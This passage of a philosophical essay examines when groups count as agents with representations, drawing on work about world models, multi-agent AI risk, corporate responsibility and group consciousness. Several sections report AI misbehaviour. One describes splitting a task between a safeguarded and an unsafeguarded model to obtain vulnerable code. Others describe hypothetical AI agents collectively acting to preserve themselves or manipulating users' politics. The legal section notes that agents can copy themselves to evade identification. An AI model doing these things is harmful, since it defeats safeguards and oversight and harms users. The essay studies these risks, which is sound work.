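The beliefs also change as they should. After another minute of heating, a reasoner who began with "18, 19 or 20" would conclude that the temperature was now 19, 20 or 21 °C, and a reading of 21 °C would narrow this to 21 °C. The thermostat then switches off, and the observer credits it with the belief "19, 20 or 21". This is correct but less precise than it could be, which Virgo and colleagues allow because a reasoner may forget information it doesn't need. The beliefs can also be false. If someone opened a window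 and the room dropped to 10 °C while the heater was off, the thermostat would still have the belief "19, 20 or 21" until the next reading.

Some of the beliefs an observer can find this way are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. An observer can credit it with the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. At the other extreme, a detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects has beliefs that depend on the evidence gathered so far. Virgo and colleagues think most interesting systems are somewhere in between, and leave open how to measure this.

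Their theorem covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness, and the system doesn't have to observe its whole environment. A collective can easily meet these conditions, at least as an idealisation, because the observer can treat the combined states of all its members as the state of one system. But this doesn't help with the test of level. If a building has ten rooms with separate thermostats, the observer can describe the building's belief as ten beliefs about single rooms, joined by "and". A belief that didn't divide this way, such as "the average is below 19 °C", would be a better sign that the group had something its members lacked. Even then, one would have to check that some state of the group stood for the average and guided what the group did.

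### Agency relative to a frame

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do, and how to interpret its way of doing it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about agency in general. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has each of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the full set of choices a reference frame.

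The boundary of a system can be drawn in more than one place. When a person uses a stick, the stick can count as part of what acts or as part of what the person acts on. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the description includes. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a meaningful change. A thermostat that responds to the temperature is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows.

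Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. Several examples in this literature fit their view. The actor and the critic are two agents in one description and one agent in another, and both descriptions predict what the system will do. A country under random dictatorship is an agent on each draw if the description includes the dictator's identity, but not if it includes only the citizens' preferences.

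Frames need not be equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would rule out treating a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Once somebody has chosen a frame, many of the remaining questions are factual. Whether a ship's chart counts as part of the crew may depend on where one draws the boundary, but one can test whether moving the pencil mark on the chart changes the ship's course.

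### What general agents must contain

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, which is a much stronger requirement than controlling one thing well. They prove that the agent's behaviour must contain accurate information about how its environment works. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change and that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. The agent sees the current state in full and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

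The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time. A researcher lets the robot choose between two goals for ten pushes, opening the door at most r times or opening it more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. An ideal robot aims for "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 3, because the door opens at most twice in 38% of cases and at most three times in 65%. From this switch, the researcher can tell that the probability is between about 26% and 36% without touching the door. Setting goals with more pushes narrows the range.

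For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

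The theorem doesn't extend to agents that act only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. The simulated countries are closer to this kind of agent, because each chooses one level of pollution for its immediate payoff.

Groups rarely see their whole environment, and many behave partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, as long as δ is below one half. The goals still concern the true states of the environment, so an agent that can't see those states may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing how the environment works.

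Generality is the hardest requirement for a group to meet. A bee swarm looking for a home has one goal and can't take on another. A prediction market produces prices but doesn't act on them. Groups that accept instructions are better candidates, such as a ship's crew that can make for any port, a company, or a team of AI agents. Even these would have to do reasonably well at a large family of goals, including peculiar ones like opening a door at most three times in ten.

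A group that met this requirement would pass the test of information, but the theorem wouldn't show whether it passed the tests of use and level. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A researcher can calculate the recovered probabilities from the group's choices, much as an engineer could calculate the average of ten thermostats.

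The model could also belong to a single member. Cifuentes shows that for the goals in the proof, once an agent has made the right first move, acting at random is as good as any other strategy, because the agent has unlimited time. Suppose one member of a group knows all the probabilities and makes the first move, and everyone then acts at random. The group would do as well on these goals as any agent could, and a researcher could recover an accurate model of the environment from the group's behaviour, even though only one member knew anything about the environment.

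## What a representation adds to the case for treating a system as an agent

An observer could successfully treat a group as an agent even if only one member knew anything about the group's surroundings and the group had no representation of its own. Whether this matters depends on the observer's purpose, which might be to predict the group, change what it does, hold it responsible for harm, or decide whether anyone owes it moral concern.

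### Predicting what a group will do

The least demanding reason to treat a system as an agent is that doing so helps predict its behavior. A model with five players predicted the simulated countries' pollution, although no country had a state that represented what the others were doing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List prefers a stronger view than Dennett's. On List's view, predictive success is good evidence that a system meets the three conditions for agency, but it isn't the same as meeting them.

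Knowing what a group represents helps an observer predict its behavior when the representation is wrong. Suppose a supermarket's computer orders more milk when its stock count falls below 20 cartons. The count is 40, but thieves have taken 30 cartons, leaving 10. An observer who treats the supermarket as a rational agent that wants to keep milk in stock will expect an order, unless they have seen the count. The intentional stance starts from what a system ought to believe in its situation, so it is least reliable when a record no longer matches the facts. The observer could explain the missing order by ascribing a false belief to the supermarket, but only after the prediction had failed.

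### Accurate records and no common purpose

A system can also represent its situation accurately and still keep undoing its own work. Shea uses "coherence" loosely to mean not acting in such self-undermining ways. His example is a person who wants both food and social status, and holds back at a buffet because friends would disapprove of gorging. Someone who held back at one moment and gorged at the next would do badly on both counts. People need a fairly stable way of trading one goal off against another, however good they are at working out how to get what they want right now.

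Instrumentalist accounts build in coherence, but realist ones do not, because each inner state can do its job even if it conflicts with the others. Shea argues that realists should therefore also require mechanisms that produce consistency and unity of purpose. He treats coherence as one way in which a system can be more or less of an agent, and accepts that people are often incoherent. A system needs these mechanisms more as its ways of choosing actions become more sophisticated, because it then has more ways to undermine its own goals.

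Shea is writing about AI systems, but the argument applies easily to groups. Suppose two programs run a shop that has no customers. Each morning, one program buys 50 crates at $10 each if there are fewer than 100 in stock. Each evening, the other sells 50 crates to a wholesaler at $8 each if the shop has less than $1,000. The shop starts with 90 crates and $1,200. On the first morning it buys 50 crates, which leaves it with $700, and in the evening it sells 50, which brings it to $1,100. It ends every day with 90 crates and $100 less than the day before. On the ninth morning it has $400 and can't afford another order.

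The stock count and the bank balance carry information, guide what the shop does and could be wrong, although here they are always accurate. The shop also has goals and acts on them, so it seems to meet List and Pettit's three conditions. But an observer who treated it as a single trader would expect it to stop losing money this way. A model with two traders who ignore each other would predict the shop's behaviour much better.

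The owner could solve the problem by letting the second program block any purchase that would take the balance below $1,000. This would make the shop more coherent without giving it a new representation, since the two programs would still use only the stock count and the balance. A more flexible solution would calculate how much another crate is worth compared with the cash it costs, and that figure would be a new state of the shop.

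List allows that a group can be an agent even when its members are in deep conflict about where it should go, as long as social scientists still need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. The judges who disagreed about a contract could still produce a consistent verdict under premise-based voting. The shop is different because the conflict affects its actions.

### Capabilities and goals that belong to no single agent

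Safety researchers worry that a set of AI systems might become an agent without anyone intending it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this "emergent agency" among seven factors that make systems of many AI agents risky. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Building mounds is an emergent capability of a termite colony because a single termite can't do it. It is also an emergent goal, because ascribing that goal to the colony helps predict what the colony does, whereas ascribing it to one termite is not much use. A group could have a goal it can't achieve, or an ability that serves no goal of its own.

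An AI system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. Hammond and colleagues illustrate an emergent goal with imagined moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together they might systematically shift the users' political views. Agents might also come to depend on one another so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself, even if no agent would do so alone.

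Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when doing so helps predict its behavior, so for them a group can have an emergent goal without having a representation. They describe the subject as speculative. Simple robots inspired by termites built large structures without central coordination in a 2014 experiment. But in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no collective agency anywhere that posed an obvious risk.

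Groups of AI systems can be dangerous without being agents. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to generate vulnerable code by combining a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model whose safeguards had failed. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. A human attacker who divided the work this way would supply the goal, and the models would not need to share any representations.

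### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the field lacks good mathematics for agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation made up of departments. Kulveit is interested in cases where the intentional stance is useful at both levels. The theory he wants would describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would fall short, because a contract is not an agent. A suitable theory should also describe conflicts between levels, as when a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

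Kulveit wants the theory to allow different levels to have different beliefs, and one level to have goals about another. A corporation, for example, might want its employees to be more loyal. The same mathematics might apply inside a single AI system, if one part tracks helpfulness to the user and another tracks harmlessness. Kulveit compares the current state of knowledge to that before game theory, when people understood a good deal about conflict and cooperation from war, gambling and board games but had no common theory.

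A commenter on Kulveit's post doubts that the hierarchy is so important, but agrees that researchers need to know when they can regard several agents as one. The commenter offers a deliberately simple test: a decision shows intent if some beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, the four results are equally likely, so the pair's expected payoff is the average of the four payoffs. At least one definite combination of heads and tails would do as well or better. Tossing coins therefore can't be the pair's single best choice, so it shows no collective intent.

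Each player can still have intent individually. A player might want the two results to match, and believe that the other would respond to heads with tails and to tails with heads, but to a coin toss with another toss. Tossing a coin is then the player's only chance of a match.

The test also attributes collective intent to two players who both choose heads, since two heads could be what the pair wants most. It does so even if the players live in different cities and neither knows that the other exists. The test shows clearly whether one could describe the pair as an agent, but it doesn't require the pair to have any state that guides what the players do. To include group beliefs in a realist's sense, Kulveit's theory will need some way to exclude such cases.

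### What an investigator could inspect or change

Suppose the moderation bots are shifting users' political views. In one version of the case, they share a table that records how long users stay on the site after seeing each kind of political post, and every bot consults it before promoting or hiding a post. An investigator could read the table, compare it with what users did, and alter an entry to see whether the bots' choices changed. If the choices changed, the investigator would have found a representation that the group uses, and could then remove the political categories or restrict who can write to the table.

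In another version, the bots share no record. Each learns separately from users' reactions, which the other bots have already influenced. An investigator could still measure the change in users' views, remove some of the bots, or change what each bot's designers reward it for. But the investigator would have no single state to read, and might have to try many combinations of bots before finding what sustains the effect.

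Hammond and colleagues warn that interpretability methods for finding goals inside one AI system may not easily extend to the goals of a group. Methods for measuring emergence may also require details about agents that outsiders and rival companies can't obtain. They expect monitoring collective agents to take much the same tools as monitoring large networks of agents, and the remedies to resemble those for collusion. Many of these tools could work even if the group has no representation.

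Locating a representation would make the investigator's job easier, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the group's goal. The table describes how users behave and doesn't include a goal of changing anyone's politics. Correcting its errors could make matters worse, because the bots would then have more accurate information about which posts keep people on the site.

### Does talk of agents hide the mechanism?

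Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think describing AI systems as agents can mislead researchers. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are arguably only living organisms. In their view, words like "belief" and "goal" put a human interpretation on mathematical operations, don't help explain how a system works, and may hide how it works. They also note that some broad definitions of an agent seem to include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They would rather study the dynamics of whole systems without assuming they contain agents.

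They also mention the difficulty of logical omniscience. Formal theories of agents often assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which is unrealistic for a person and even more so for an organisation. If a company believes whatever its employees believe and knows everything that follows, then the company whose engineer and salesperson never compared their two temperatures knew that its valve would fail.

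This is a good objection to treating a successful prediction as an explanation, but it is weaker against a claim about a particular state inside a group. "The building thinks it is cold" explains little about how the heating works, while "the controller averages ten readings and fires the boiler when the result is below 19 °C" describes the mechanism. Avoiding talk of agents also has risks. Someone who regarded the moderation bots as separate tools might check each one, find nothing wrong, and miss what they were doing together.

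### When a company is fit to be held responsible

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that its operator was extremely sloppy about safety, yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses the case to illustrate a responsibility gap, a harm that the responsibility of individuals doesn't seem to fully cover. He thinks that holding the company itself responsible could close such a gap, but warns that the gap alone doesn't prove the company was responsible. If pedestrians get hurt in a freak stampede, for example, nobody may be to blame, and the crowd is certainly not a responsible agent.

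On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be a moral agent, meaning it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and let those judgments guide it. It must have the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough freedom and control to choose.

A moral agent must first be an agent, so on List's definition it needs representational states. This requirement is easy to meet, since he accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as having them. Moral agency is more demanding. A company might have it through an ethics committee or compliance department whose judgments affect what the company does. Others could then give the company reasons to act differently and expect it to respond. To the objection that only the members respond to reasons, List answers that the company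 need only respond as a whole, however its members bring this about.

The valve company could meet the condition on information by having easy access to both temperatures, even if no state of the company represented the coming failure. To meet the condition on moral agency, however, the company must be guided by a judgment that a sale would be wrong. It would not meet this condition if the ethics committee made that judgment and everyone ignored it. Responsibility in List's sense therefore seems to require some representation that guides the company, but not a representation of every harm for which the company is responsible.

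List thinks that when a company is held responsible, its members still share responsibility to the extent that they knowingly carried out its actions, authorised them or designed the organisation. He says the same about the people who operate, own or design an AI system.

### Liability without an answer about representation

List proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. An autonomous AI system in such a setting should either meet this requirement itself or have legal representatives who take full responsibility for what it does. Either way, assets or insurance might be needed to pay for harm.

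To make an AI system a moral agent, engineers could program moral rules into it or train it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to verify in advance, but writing down all of morality is extremely hard, and training may come closer to human judgment. List also discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Such a record might help investigators find out what the robot represented just before an accident.

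If making a system responsible is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. A court could apply this rule to the boiler as easily as to an AI system, without asking whether either has a representation. List also mentions a referee's suggestion that, because negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, an owner might be liable when an AI system acts unreasonably on the owner's behalf, even if the system can't respond to moral reasons.

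All these rules require a victim to know which system caused the harm. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that this will often be hard, because AI agents can copy themselves, move between data centres mid-conversation and disappear within seconds. They say the law needs a "thin" identity that links an agent's actions to a person or company, and a "thick" identity that distinguishes one agent from another, so that a penalty affects the agent whose goals led to the harm.

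The proposed solution is the A-corp, a corporation that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its human owners, and the government would issue the corporation a digital key that proves which agents act for it and gives access to its assets. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so a court that can seize these resources has some power over them.

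Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the agent that holds the key to be careful about which other agents it trusts, because it could lose the assets if it chooses badly. They also expect A-corps whose agents have conflicting goals to run out of resources and dissolve, as the shop with two programs would, so in Shea's terms the market would select for coherence.

A court could take an A-corp's money without deciding whether the A-corp had any representation of its own. Deterrence requires a little more, since something has to register the threat and act on it, but a single agent with the key could do that. The argument from selection is less reassuring, because an A-corp could cause a lot of damage before it dissolved and might then have nothing left to pay its victims, although the insurance that List proposes would help. Its survival would also show only that its agents worked well together,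 which they could do while committing fraud.

Argentina's government sent a bill for "Automated Companies" to Congress in May 2026. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the bill makes such a company liable for harm its AI agents cause, but does not provide the registry, keys or disclosure of owners that would help victims identify the company responsible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them identifiable. Their reply addresses worries about anonymity better than worries about power, because a registered company can still have too much influence.

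### A nation that acts as a brain

Giving a company legal rights doesn't have to mean that it matters for its own sake. List calls rights derivative if they are justified by something else they promote. For example, a university has the right to own buildings and hire staff because this helps it serve people. These rights don't depend on whether the university has representations. List thinks companies and AI systems could have derivative rights if these promoted the interests of people and perhaps other living creatures.

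An entity that matters for its own sake would have a claim to non-derivative rights. List proposes that such an entity must be conscious or have the potential for consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that entity. If sophisticated agency were enough, a company with abilities like a person's would have a person's moral status. Restricting that status to humans would avoid this result, but List considers this arbitrary, partly because it would exclude great apes.

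A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, quoted by Pautz and Stoljar in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, separates agency from consciousness. A billion people in China receive two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows a simple instruction for which signal to send in a particular situation, and together they act as the body's brain. For an hour, the system could work just as a human mind does, yet Block thinks there is "prima facie doubt" about whether it would have any experiences.

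The nation would probably have a group-level representation. If someone put a cup in front of the artificial body, some pattern of signals would do what a person's brain state does when they see a cup. The pattern would guide the body's hand, and would misrepresent the object if it were only a picture of a cup. No citizen would need to know anything about a cup. If Block's doubt is justified, a system could have such a representation and still lack what List requires for moral standing.

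Other philosophers find the doubt less convincing. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, summarises an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel that starts from the view that consciousness arises from how matter is organised. People who hold this view usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens with very different bodies could be. If an alien's body parts could separate and still exchange information as before, we would have no good reason to think it had lost consciousness. By the same reasoning, a group of people with the right organisation could be conscious too. Schwitzgebel concludes that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true.

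### How much information a group integrates

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with the help of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. To measure this, imagine cutting the system into two parts, A and B. Hold A's present state fixed, choose B's state at random, and see how uncertain this makes A's next state. Then do the same the other way round. In a simplified version of the measure that List uses,

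Φ = H(A next | A now) + H(B next | B now)

Here H is entropy, calculated with the other part's state chosen at random. The cut divides the system where the two parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes.

Suppose two switches swap states at every step. If the first switch's state is fixed and the second's is random, the first switch's next state is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The same is true with the switches reversed, so Φ is 2. Now suppose four switches form two such pairs, with no connection between the pairs. Neither pair affects the other across a cut between them, so Φ is 0 for the whole system, although it is 2 for each pair.

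List argues that companies and states are more like the four switches. Each of their departments depends more on what happens inside it than on the others. A board of directors would still function reasonably well if part of it behaved at random. Much of the information processing in a group happens inside its members' heads. He concludes that a typical group has a much lower Φ than even a mouse's brain, and so has little or no consciousness.

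Nobody has measured Φ for a company, so this is an informed guess. The second reason also depends on how divided the board is. If one of nine directors voted at random and the other eight were each equally likely to vote either way, those eight would split evenly about 27% of the time, and the random vote would decide the outcome. If the board usually agreed, the random vote would rarely change the result.

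Integrated information theory is controversial, as List acknowledges, but he needs only the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary for a high level of consciousness. The theory's supporters point out that it could explain why the cerebral cortex seems to produce consciousness while the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not. However, a system's Φ does not depend on what its states stand for. The two switches have a positive Φ without representing anything, and a company could keep excellent records with very little integration between its departments.

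The theory has another rule that counts against group consciousness. When one system is part of another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. People integrate far more information than the groups they belong to, so the groups would not be conscious. Kramer objects that the rule makes systems gain or lose consciousness for strange reasons. Tononi accepts that a camera is very slightly conscious, so a camera would apparently lose its consciousness if it were built into a conscious robot. Kramer argues that groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very different from their members'.

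The dispute also affects whether a group can be morally responsible. Kramer discusses Baddorf's argument that a group can't be accountable unless it has a mind, and can't have a mind unless it is capable of consciousness. List denies that responsibility requires consciousness. If Baddorf is right and groups are incapable of consciousness, the ferry company could not have been morally accountable for the deaths, although a court could still have made it pay.
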